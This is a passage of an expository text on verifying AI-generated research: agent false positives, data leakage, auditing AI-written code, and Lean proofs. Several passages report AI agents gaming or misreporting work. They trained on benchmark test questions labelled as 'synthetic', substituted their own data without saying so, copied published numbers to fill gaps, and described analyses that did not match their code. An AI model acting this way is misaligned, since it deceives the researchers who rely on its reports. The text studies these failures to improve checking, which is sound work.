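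Correcting for the number of tries requires knowing that number, but an agent may report only its best result. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) tested four agents that decided for themselves how much evidence was enough. The agents received samples of 700 months of simulated investment returns with eight possible predictors, and had to say whether their forecasting model would beat the historical average. In 110 of the samples nothing predicted the returns, yet GPT-6.1 Sol reported a successful model in 16 per cent of these, Claude Opus 5.5 in 34 per cent and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44 per cent. A conventional test with Holm's correction gave a false positive in 8 per cent.

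Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to report success only if they would reject chance at the 5 per cent level after allowing for everything they had tried. False positives fell to between 0 and 3 per cent, but the detection rate for weak, real predictors also fell, from 74 to 45 per cent for Opus, from 71 to 15 for Terra and from 59 to 6 for Sol. A conventional test strict enough to give only 1 per cent false positives would have detected about 25 per cent of these predictors, so Terra and Sol had overcorrected. It is probably better to let the agent propose a model and have a fixed program apply the test.

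### Many AI analysts with the same data

Tests are harder to count when they come from choices within an analysis, such as which records to exclude or which variables to adjust for. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

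Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a similar study with 4,946 runs by AI agents. They used the football data, a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and survey data on whether people who watch more television news have policy views closer to their stated ideology. Four language models analysed each data set under five prompts. One was neutral, one was sceptical of the hypothesis and one was enthusiastic about it. The other two told the agent to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and one of these demanded the strongest possible evidence by any means.

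The researchers fixed the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate, for each data set. For the football data, it was the difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, adjusted for other factors. Without a fixed estimand, one agent might have reported a difference in probabilities and another an odds ratio, and they would have seemed to disagree when they had answered different questions.

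The agents' conclusions still differed a great deal. On the television question, even the analyses that passed an audit differed on the direction of the effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most extreme prompt than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the television data and 66 for the programming trial. The choice of model also affected the results, though less for the television data than for the other two datasets.

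The sceptical and enthusiastic prompts, which did not ask for a search, differed only modestly in their results. Liu found a larger effect from mild wording. When told that earlier research pointed to a real signal, Opus reported success in 61 per cent of samples, compared with 46 per cent under neutral instructions and 32 per cent when told that prediction was very unlikely to work. The effects may differ because Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand and asked for a standard test of it, while Liu's agents could choose their own standard of evidence.

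An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of every run and passed 67 per cent of them. It rejected between 21 and 23 per cent of runs under the three milder prompts and more than half under the two that asked for supporting evidence. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not remove them. The auditor also missed some runs in which the agent had mixed up the direction of the effect, for example by reporting support for a hypothesis that its own estimate contradicted. Such mistakes affected fewer than 1 per cent of analyses, and the researchers corrected them with a simple rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four analysts, and the auditor rejected its runs least often. Its analyses may have been better, or it may have missed the same kinds of error as an auditor that it made as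 an analyst.

Many of the conflicting analyses are defensible, so a better auditor would not solve the main problem. Bertran and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole spread of results along with the exact prompts. Running an analysis 30 times now takes little effort. A conclusion that holds in 29 of the runs deserves more trust than one that holds in 16, although all 30 could share a mistake.

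### Testing a predictive model on unseen data

A model that predicts which patients have hypertension could memorise the patients used to build it and so score perfectly on them. Researchers therefore set aside some of the data as a test set and fit the model only to the rest, the training set. Data leakage occurs when the model benefits from information it would not have in real use, which usually makes its test score too high.

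Suppose 1,000 patients each visited a clinic ten times, and a program puts a random fifth of the 10,000 visits in the test set. For any visit in the test set, the chance that the patient's other nine visits are also there is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. Almost every patient in the test set is therefore also in the training set. If the model can identify patients from their height and blood group, it can reproduce their diagnoses without having learned anything useful about hypertension. Putting all of a patient's visits in the same set prevents this. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists a much higher score when splitting by record than when splitting by patient as a warning sign of this kind of leakage.

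*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. One paper predicted hypertension from data that included whether patients were taking hypertension drugs. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These numbers do not show how common leakage is overall, because the list includes only reviews that found problems.

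Leakage can change the conclusion of a whole line of research. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the advantage largely disappeared. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found leakage in 57 per cent of the papers it reviewed on language models in computer security.

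*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares five kinds of leakage and points out that they expose the model to different information. Rescaling all the data together before splitting it usually reveals less than training on the test cases, though it can still be harmful.

### Leakage in work by AI agents

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two AI systems that carry out research projects and write them up. In one experiment they secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the yes-or-no labels in the test set. Even a perfect classifier should then score only about 80 or 70 per cent, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test labels. Neither system had done so, but one of them, The AI Scientist v2, reported scores between 97 and 100 per cent in four of 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a subset or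 with data it had made itself, and its papers did not always mention this.

Both systems also favoured results with high test scores. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate studies and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49 per cent of trials, compared with none before the change. Selecting results by test score is a form of multiple testing, because the highest of several scores is partly luck.

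An experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026) shows how quickly repeated selection can make a held-out test unreliable. A coding agent searched for a way to estimate an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on only 32. The agent could see each method's error in predicting the scores of six models, each held out in turn. Over 34 methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the researchers had withheld throughout, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

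Some agents train on the test data. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which asks agents to train language models, recorded 23 flags for contamination across five agents. Most often, the agents had loaded the benchmark's test questions and trained on them. Some had put test questions in their scripts as "synthetic" examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no violations in any run.

A checker needs the code and logs to find most of these flaws. When Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor only the finished papers, it correctly judged whether they contained a particular flaw 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. With the logs and code it was right 74 per cent of the time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that found leakage in the code of a paper on molecular networks. The code had added predictions about the test cases to the network before testing the model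 on those cases. A human expert confirmed the leakage and found that the code also used test scores to choose between models, which the AI had missed.

### The rule of three

When a machine produces thousands of results, nobody may have time to check them all, but a random sample can put a limit on the error rate. Suppose that a checker examines n results chosen at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is e, the probability of this is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this probability to 5 per cent:

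(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

n·ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e ≈ 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. If n random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time. The limit is about 3 per cent after 100 clean checks and about 1 per cent after 300, which still allows up to about 100 errors in a collection of 10,000 results.

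The rule assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker misses a fraction m of errors, the limit rises to 3/(n(1 − m)), so with a miss rate of 0.3 the 300 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 1.4 per cent. The sample must also be random. If the checker picks the results that are easiest to check, the limit is a poor guide to the error rate among the others. Checking 300 statements from three reports provides weaker evidence than checking 300 from separate reports, because one early mistake can cause many errors in the same report.

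### How experts graded Kosmos

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, used sampling to estimate the accuracy of their own AI system. Kosmos takes a data set and a broad research question and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. The team took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. For statements about the data, the experts did their own analysis without seeing Kosmos's code. They marked 79.4 per cent of the 102 statements as supported.

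| Type of statement | Supported | Accuracy (%) | 95% confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5 | 74–92 |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1 | 64–92 |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9 | 36–77 |

The counts are inferred from the published percentages, and the confidence intervals are calculated from those counts with Wilson's formula, a standard method. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because the statements came from only three reports, which the team chose as representative.

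In one refuted data statement, Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, which made a weak correlation look very strong. In a refuted interpretation, Kosmos took a difference in one type of brain fat as a sign of adaptation to cold. That type made up 31.0 per cent of the total in cooled mice and 30.0 per cent in mice kept warm. The expert doubted that such a small difference meant anything, partly because untreated mice were in between, at 30.6 per cent. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos often misinterprets results because it confuses statistical significance with scientific importance.

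The experts judged each interpretation assuming that the analysis behind it was correct. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that an analysis and its interpretation are both right is only about 50 per cent (0.855 × 0.579). Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims, so a reader should expect about five to be wrong. Newer systems may well do better, but this kind of evaluation needs only a few experts and can be repeated for each one.

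### What software can do and what the user must know

Software can calculate p-values, correct them for any number of recorded tests and keep test data out of an agent's reach. It can also block some kinds of leakage. *EDM-ARS* (2026), an AI system for education research, rejects predictors from a later survey round than the outcome and requires a review of any model with an AUC above 0.95. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) But a leak that raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.80 would not trigger that review.

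*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes another automatic test, for models that issue hourly alarms about patients. The test deletes the end of each patient's record and runs the code again. An alarm at 3 p.m. should not depend on a measurement taken at 6 p.m., so if alarms from before the deleted part change, the code was using information from the future.

Choosing the estimand is harder to automate because it depends on what the user wants to decide. A small p-value for the fall two hours after a dose does not help a doctor who wants to know the average over a day. An agent can suggest an estimand, but someone who treats patients is better placed to choose it.

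The choice of score raises the same problem. Zhou and colleagues compared two AI-built models for diabetes that ranked patients by risk almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.670 and 0.671. One model's predicted probabilities were wrong by an average of 0.6 percentage points and the other's by 15.4. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20 per cent would be much worse off with the second model. When the researchers included the accuracy of the probabilities in the agents' instructions, the average error across runs fell from 17.2 to 1.6 points.

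The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one independent observation. Suppose a file contains 50 blood pressure readings for each group, five from each of ten patients. A program that treats every row as a separate patient will calculate a p-value of 0.008. If each patient's readings are nearly identical, the file holds little more information than ten readings per group, and the correct p-value is about 0.23. If the file has no column that identifies the patients, someone has to know how the clinic collected the readings.

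Handling confounders also requires knowledge of the subject. A confounder is something that affects both who receives a treatment and how they fare, such as age. Software can adjust only for confounders that were recorded. Adjusting for every recorded variable can also mislead. If a drug lowers blood pressure by making patients lose fluid, adjusting for fluid loss will hide part of the drug's effect.

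Finally, the user has to judge whether the test set resembles the cases of interest. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so the model probably scored higher than it would have in the general population. They also cite pneumonia models that worked on X-rays from one hospital but not on those from another, because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently. A test set from the first hospital could not have revealed this, but a radiographer who had worked at both might have expected it.

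## Auditing AI-written data analysis code

A program that treats 50 readings from ten patients as if they came from 50 patients will not report an error. A computer stops when it cannot carry out an instruction, such as opening a file that does not exist, but it can average the wrong column without stopping. Mistakes that produce a wrong result and no warning are called silent errors.

*Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs across three benchmarks in which DS-STAR, an AI agent for data science, scored zero. Of these, 405 (70 per cent) ended with a normal-looking but wrong result and no report of a problem. The percentage excludes successful runs, so it is not the agent's overall error rate, but a user who relied on error messages would have missed most of the failures. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI across the research process, also warn that generated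 code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm.

### How a script can run cleanly and be wrong

Many silent errors occur when the code selects rows or combines tables. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long analyses, has a category for errors made when an agent understood the task but wrote the wrong code, such as merging the right tables by the wrong key, filtering with the wrong boundary or removing the wrong duplicates. *DataSage* (2025) describes an agent that had to judge whether a summer marketing campaign affected sales. The sales table stored dates as text and the marketing table stored them in a special date format, so no dates matched and the combined table was empty. An empty table can easily be mistaken for evidence that the campaign had no impact.

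An agent's description of its work may not match its code. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says it excluded trial accounts when its query includes them. The paper also warns that an agent may select patients by visit date when the question is about diagnosis date.

Missing values cause similar trouble. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), AI models prepared data from a long-running survey. Scripts by the weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, ran without warnings and produced variables that looked well formed. But the model had labelled a set of missing incomes "1" instead of "−1", and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed this. Data prepared by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave the same coefficients as the correct data in all six regressions. The choice of model matters, but an ordinary user has no correct data set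 to test a model against.

### A merge that shrinks the standard error

Suppose that five patients take the blood pressure drug and five take a placebo. Their blood pressure falls by these amounts in mmHg, where a minus sign means a rise:

Drug: 2, 6, 10, 14, 18

Placebo: −6, −2, 2, 6, 10

The averages are 10 and 2, so the difference is 8. In each group the squared distances from the average add up to 160, which gives a variance of 160/4 = 40. The standard error of the difference is √(40/5 + 40/5) = 4, and a t-test gives a p-value of 0.08.

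Now suppose the agent adds each patient's age from a second file, which has one row for each clinic visit. Every patient made four visits, so merging the files by patient number matches each patient with four rows. The table grows from 10 rows to 40, and every fall in pressure appears four times.

The averages are still 10 and 2. But the program now counts 20 patients in each group, although no patients were added, and each group's squared distances add up to 640. The variance is 640/19 = 33.7, the standard error is √(33.7/20 + 33.7/20) = 1.84, and the p-value is about 0.0001, which makes a weak result look very strong.

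Rerunning the code would give the same numbers, and a chart of the two averages would look right. Counting the rows reveals the mistake, because the table had 10 rows before the merge and 40 after it. The table still has only 10 distinct patient numbers, so the extra rows must be duplicates. In most data analysis languages, a programmer can also specify that a merge should match each patient with exactly one row, and the program will stop if it doesn't.

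The estimate also changes if patients differ in their number of visits. Suppose the patient whose pressure fell by 18 made eight visits. The average for the drug group then rises to 11.3 and the difference to 9.3. Sicker patients tend to visit more often, so this distortion may well depend on how ill patients are.

After a merge, the checker should count distinct patients as well as rows, because a merge that loses ten patients and duplicates ten others leaves the number of rows unchanged. In one case in *Fail Loudly*, an agent lost a whole year of data by using an inner join, which keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables. The paper's auditing tool, RADAR, had recorded what the agent printed while inspecting its tables, and this record revealed the missing year.

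### Testing code when nobody knows the answer

Software engineers usually test a program by giving it an input for which they know the correct output. They call any means of knowing that output a test oracle. Analysts often have no test oracle, since they would not need the analysis if they already knew the answer. One of several ways around this problem is to count rows and cases. In a drug trial, for example, the checker can know how many patients to expect without knowing whether the drug works.

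The most direct check is to run the code on invented data with a known answer. The checker chooses a true effect, say a fall of 8 mmHg, and generates patients who show that effect plus some random variation. The checker saves these data in the same format as the real data and runs the agent's code unchanged. The code should report a fall of about 8 mmHg. *A Reproducible Demonstration of AI-Assisted Scientific Workflow on Canonical Benchmarks* (Fung, 2026) applied this test to code written largely by a generative AI system. The code had to estimate five constants from simulated measurements of a vibration that dies away, and its 95 per cent intervals contained all five true values. This is encouraging, but it is only one simulated data set. Repeating the test hundreds of times with new simulated data would show whether the intervals contain the true values about 95 per cent of the time.

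The faulty merge left the estimated difference at 8, so checking the estimate alone would not expose it. The checker should also simulate many trials of a drug that has no effect. With five patients in each group, correct code would report a p-value below 0.05 in about 5 per cent of these trials, and the code with the faulty merge in about 38 per cent. The simulated visits file must also have four rows for each patient, because a file with one row per patient would not trigger the mistake.

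For code that solves equations, the checker can start from an answer and work back to the problem. This is the method of manufactured solutions. Fung's example is Poisson's equation, which describes, among other things, the steady temperature u of a heated plate:

−(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²) = f(x, y)

Here f is the heating at each point. For a square plate with sides of length 1, the checker chooses the temperature u = sin(πx)·sin(πy). Differentiating u twice in each direction gives f = 2π²·sin(πx)·sin(πy). The checker gives the code this f and compares the temperature the code calculates with the chosen u.

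The code's result will differ slightly from the true temperature because the code calculates the temperature only at points on a grid. A convergence test checks whether this error shrinks at the right rate as the grid becomes finer. For the standard method that Fung used, the error should be proportional to the square of the spacing between points. The true temperature at the centre of the plate is 1. With ten steps across the plate, correct code gives 1.0083, and with 20 steps it gives 1.0021, so halving the spacing divides the error by four. If the code contains a mistake, the error often only halves or stops shrinking.

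This solution is zero along every edge and stays the same when x and y are swapped, so it would not expose code that ignored the edge temperatures or confused the two directions. A less symmetrical solution would be a better test. Even a perfect score would show only that the code solves Poisson's equation, which may not be the right equation for the plate.

Metamorphic tests do not require a known answer. The checker changes the input in a way that should change the output by a known amount, or not at all, and runs the code again. For example, the checker can delete the end of a patient's record and see whether earlier alarms change. The table shows four such tests applied to the code with the faulty merge.

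| Change to the input | What must happen | Code with the faulty merge |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows | Nothing changes | Passes |
| Swap the labels "drug" and "placebo" | The difference becomes −8 | Passes |
| Add 5 mmHg to every fall in the drug group | The difference becomes 13 | Passes |
| Add a fifth visit for every patient | Nothing changes | Fails: the standard error drops from 1.84 to 1.63 |

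The checker can think of adding a visit only if they know that the visits file exists and that the analysis should take only ages from it. Even a long list of metamorphic tests may miss an error nobody thought of.

Finally, the checker can trace one case by hand from the raw file to the result. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary company that asks an AI assistant how many distinct products bought in November were returned. The assistant adds up the units returned instead of counting products, so it answers five when the correct answer is two. A checker who traced an order for several units of one product would see it add more than one to the total. It is also worth tracing an awkward case, such as a patient who left a trial early.

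### What scientists do in practice

Few researchers seem to use such tests on AI-written code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* analysed 506 accounts, collected in summer 2025, in which researchers described one recent task and how they judged the AI's output. Apart from running the code, the most common checks were inspecting its output (23 per cent) and reading the code (19 per cent). Only 14 people (2.8 per cent) mentioned a set of automated tests. Ten had asked a colleague or supervisor, six had checked some of the mathematics by hand and two had used another AI tool.

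Some of the informal checks were good. One researcher made two small mock files whose answer was easy to work out, and another tried the code on a small data set with a known regression result. Others admitted to being less thorough. One said that the longer and more complicated a program became, the less they read it and the more they just ran it to see what happened.

More experienced programmers did not report more kinds of check. Researchers' confidence in their own evaluation barely correlated with the number of checks they reported (0.05). It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and their confidence that they could do the task alone (0.30). A colleague's assurance that the code is fine is therefore weak evidence unless they can say what they tested.

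These accounts probably understate how much people check. They are recollections of single tasks, nearly all from people in the United States, and researchers may not have mentioned checks they consider routine. In the same survey, 29 per cent said they regularly use unit tests, which check small parts of a program, in their programming generally.

### How well people find the errors

Gu and colleagues observed 22 professional analysts as they checked AI-generated analyses of real data sets. The analysts could read the assistant's explanation and code, open the intermediate tables and view summary charts. They checked both what the AI had done (procedure-oriented) and whether the data made sense (data-oriented), often switching between the two, particularly when they noticed a problem.

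*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* reports that these analysts checked the procedure first and turned to the data once something looked wrong. This order can miss silent errors. A line of code that merges two files by patient number looks normal, so an analyst who waits for suspicious code may never open the merged table and notice that 40 rows is the wrong number.

Auditing an AI-written analysis is harder for people who do not program. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight analyses by the language model Llama 3.1 70B. The data covered 27 weeks of sales at an imaginary television company. Participants saw a plain-language description of each analysis but not the code. Virk and Liu told them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to restate its methods.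 Each participant was paid $8, and the three best performers were offered a $6 bonus.

The participants found many real flaws, but they caught none consistently, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad decision. One task was to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed this. Most failed to object that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, although noticing this took more knowledge of marketing than of statistics.

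In a second survey, with 18 people, Virk and Liu set out the AI's method in separate steps. Eight of nine people now noticed the problem with the price. When the description also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine did, though the alternatives seemed to help with some other tasks. The groups are too small to show much about which format is best. The task was also easier than in ordinary use, because Virk and Liu had made sure that every description matched the code. Someone who sees only the description cannot discover a faulty merge in the code.

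Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with researchers, described in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 people to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, find errors in its code and data, and propose two further analyses to test its conclusions. Every event included two papers with real coding errors that the organisers had found earlier but not made public. The errors included incorrect merges and inconsistent choices of sample.

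Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT (GPT-4 and GPT-4o) however they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to look at the paper, data or code themselves. An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the paper's claims.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results (%) | 94 | 91 | 37 |
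| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

AI-assisted teams were about as good as human-only teams at reproducing results, but they found fewer than half as many major errors. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), though the experiment does not establish its cause. Perhaps people read the code less closely when they had an assistant. Human-only teams varied widely in how many errors they found, so some must have found far more than average.

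The 103 teams missed about 85 per cent of the known errors on average. The AI-led teams missed the most, but judging from the differences between the groups, even human-only teams missed nearly 80 per cent, although they had the code and data. Most teams had still reproduced the published numbers, because rerunning code repeats any errors in it.

### What newer agents achieve

The models in that experiment are now old, and agents have become much better at reproducing results. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two coding agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, completed 93.4 per cent of the tasks correctly, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 62.1 per cent. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0 per cent of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8 per cent. Much of the gap arose because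 Codex often could not get old code to run, whereas Claude Code repaired missing packages and file paths every time. Stronger models have been released since.

These scores can't be compared directly with the 37 per cent for AI-led teams. Alizadeh and colleagues used only papers whose code produced the same results three times in a row when people ran it, apart from ten tasks that lacked the necessary data or code. They also tested whether agents could reproduce a result, not whether they could find a mistake in it.

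The ten impossible tasks are the most informative for an auditor. Given only the code and data, both agents correctly reported every time that they could not reproduce the result. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's score on these tasks fell to 63 per cent and Codex's to 90 per cent. When they were also told to choose analyses that came closest to the published results, Claude Code scored 70 per cent and Codex 60 per cent. When they failed, the agents had typically copied numbers from the paper to fill the gaps. Ten tasks is a small sample, but it is easy to hide the expected answer from an agent that is checking an analysis.

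### What logs and code add for reviewers

Reviewers of a finished paper usually work with much less material. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which human reviewers found a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript, and training the reviewers helped little.

The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested did much better when it had the logs and code as well as the paper. Its accuracy rose from 46 to 80 per cent for data leakage, the largest gain, and from 54 to 70 per cent for selective reporting of the best test result. The logs record discarded runs, which papers seldom mention.

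With full access, the auditor detected 78 per cent of the faults but also flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a fault, it would flag 78 of those and 270 of the 900 sound ones. Fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right, so someone would have to check each one in the code.

The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small model, so these figures may not apply to current models or to human reviewers. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, teams with access to the code did not always find its errors. But without access, a reviewer has almost no chance of finding a duplicated merge, so journals have good reason to ask for logs and code.

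### An order for the audit

A research group could check an AI-written analysis in the following order:

| Step | What to do | Main skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before looking at the result, write down the estimand, what one row represents and how many cases to expect | Knowledge of how the data arose, statistics |
| 2 | Run everything again from the raw files on a clean computer | Programming |
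| 3 | List the values in every column that the analysis uses, and find out what the odd ones mean | Knowledge of how the data arose |
| 4 | Count rows and distinct cases after each filter and merge, and explain every change | Programming to count, knowledge of the data to explain |
| 5 | Trace one ordinary case and one awkward case by hand | Knowledge of how the data arose |
| 6 | Run the code on synthetic data, with and without an effect, and try a few metamorphic tests | Statistics, programming |
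| 7 | Read the code and compare it with the estimand and the agent's description | Programming, statistics |
| 8 | Search the logs for unreported analyses and for leakage | Statistics |

The early steps are mostly quick, and they catch mistakes that would make the later ones a waste of time. Reading the code comes late because by then the reader knows which lines handle the awkward cases. After any correction, the group should repeat the counts, since fixing one merge can easily cause errors in the next. If the result is important enough, a second analyst can also rewrite the analysis without seeing the original code.

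One person seldom has all the skills in the table. A programmer can report that a filter reduced 1,200 patients to 1,130, but the nurse who ran the clinic may be needed to judge whether 70 patients really moved away. The nurse needs only a list of the counts and a plain explanation of each filter, and does not have to read the code.

Knowing how the data arose is often the hardest of these skills to replace, because there may be no written record of it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes agents that tried to reproduce a study based on the International Social Survey Programme. In the 1996 data, a household income of 999,996 means the person did not answer. If one respondent in 100 has this value and the rest have an average income of 30,000, a program that treats it as a real income will calculate an average of about 39,700.

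A careful programmer might spot a number like that, but would find it much harder to guess how the original researchers had classified people outside the labour force or matched the education codes of 1996 with those of 2006. Neither the paper nor its supplement explained these choices. The agents made reasonable guesses that differed from run to run, and their sample sizes varied by up to about 1,000 respondents. The original researchers' archived code would have shown which choices they made, but the agents did not have it.

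## Formal proof

Every step in a formal proof follows from the axioms of mathematics by a fixed rule of logic, and a program checks every step. The proof therefore has no gaps to fill by guessing. By contrast, an agent that reproduces a survey analysis may have to guess how the original researchers classified people outside the labour force, because the paper leaves this out. Proof assistants are programs that help people write and check formal proofs. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

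Until recently, people had to write formal proofs themselves. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean needs a formal statement, which is the theorem written in a language the program can read, and a proof object, which is a complete record of the argument. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the proof object and accepts or rejects it.

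Take a very simple theorem: if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. Lean treats every statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "p and q" is a pair, with a proof of p in first place and a proof of q in second place. The proof object for the theorem is a rule that turns any such pair, h, into another pair:

h ↦ (second part of h, first part of h)

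The kernel works out the type of the result. The second part of h proves q and the first part proves p, so the new pair proves "q and p". This matches the formal statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the rule had returned h unchanged, the result would prove "p and q", and the kernel would reject it because the types would not match.

The kernel's check does not depend on what p and q are about, how anyone thought of the proof, or whether a fluent explanation might persuade a human referee. It applies the same kind of comparison to a proof with millions of steps, so it can check an argument that no person has understood.

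People and AI systems write their proofs in a more convenient language. A much larger part of Lean, the elaborator, fills in the details and builds the proof object. The elaborator has bugs, but the kernel should catch any wrong proof that the elaborator lets through, as one participant explains in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025).

Lean proofs normally start from three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if they imply each other. The second allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third allows it to treat equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as equal. The kernel also accepts any axioms an author adds, so someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

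Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, which makes this trick easy to detect. The list also shows any use of "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof. In 2025 a user noticed that some published proofs by the AI model DeepSeek-Prover V2 were false. The proofs relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that could insert "sorry" without a warning, and listing their axioms would have exposed the problem.

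### Whether the formal statement is the right one

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one that AI has written. They appear in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
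4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Even a short statement can be wrong. Buzzard gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, in Lean code that compiles without trouble:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample to the statement, and no proof of it will compile.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone correctly limits a, b and c to positive numbers but also accidentally requires c to be smaller than a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ, so aⁿ + bⁿ cannot equal cⁿ. Lean would accept a proof a few lines long and would not flag the mistake.

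Most people who know both Lean and the mathematics could spot either mistake. The statement is much harder to read when it uses concepts that Mathlib, Lean's main library, does not yet contain. Human experts have carefully checked Mathlib's more than 100,000 definitions, but research mathematics often needs others. Buzzard cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

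The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, including those of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks by far the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against some errors, such as a faulty definition that leaves a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and have no proof. But it would not reveal an entry that accidentally matched every group, which would make the theorem true but worthless.

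Lean code published with a paper does not always state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and in around 38 cases (13 per cent) the main theorem was missing from the code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

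*The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, reports a similar problem with the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, yet 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

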